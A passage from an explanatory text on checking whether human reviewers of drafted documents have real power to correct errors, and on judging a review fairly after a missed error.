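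The office should also find out whether its reviewers can change anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but give reviewers little real power. It suggests looking at the quality of reviewers' corrections, how often they refer problems to someone else, reports of near misses, and whether their objections changed the outcome. If a clerk flagged a missing safety warning and the manager sent the letter anyway because it was late, the office's process failed even though the clerk caught the error.

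These records also help an outsider judge a review after something goes wrong. One missed error doesn't prove the reviewer was careless, since even the ideal reviewer in our example lets through about one wrong draft in 118. The outsider learns more by asking whether the reviewer had the source and enough time, whether the error was in a claim the office should have ranked as dangerous, and whether earlier tests had already shown that reviewers were missing errors of that kind.
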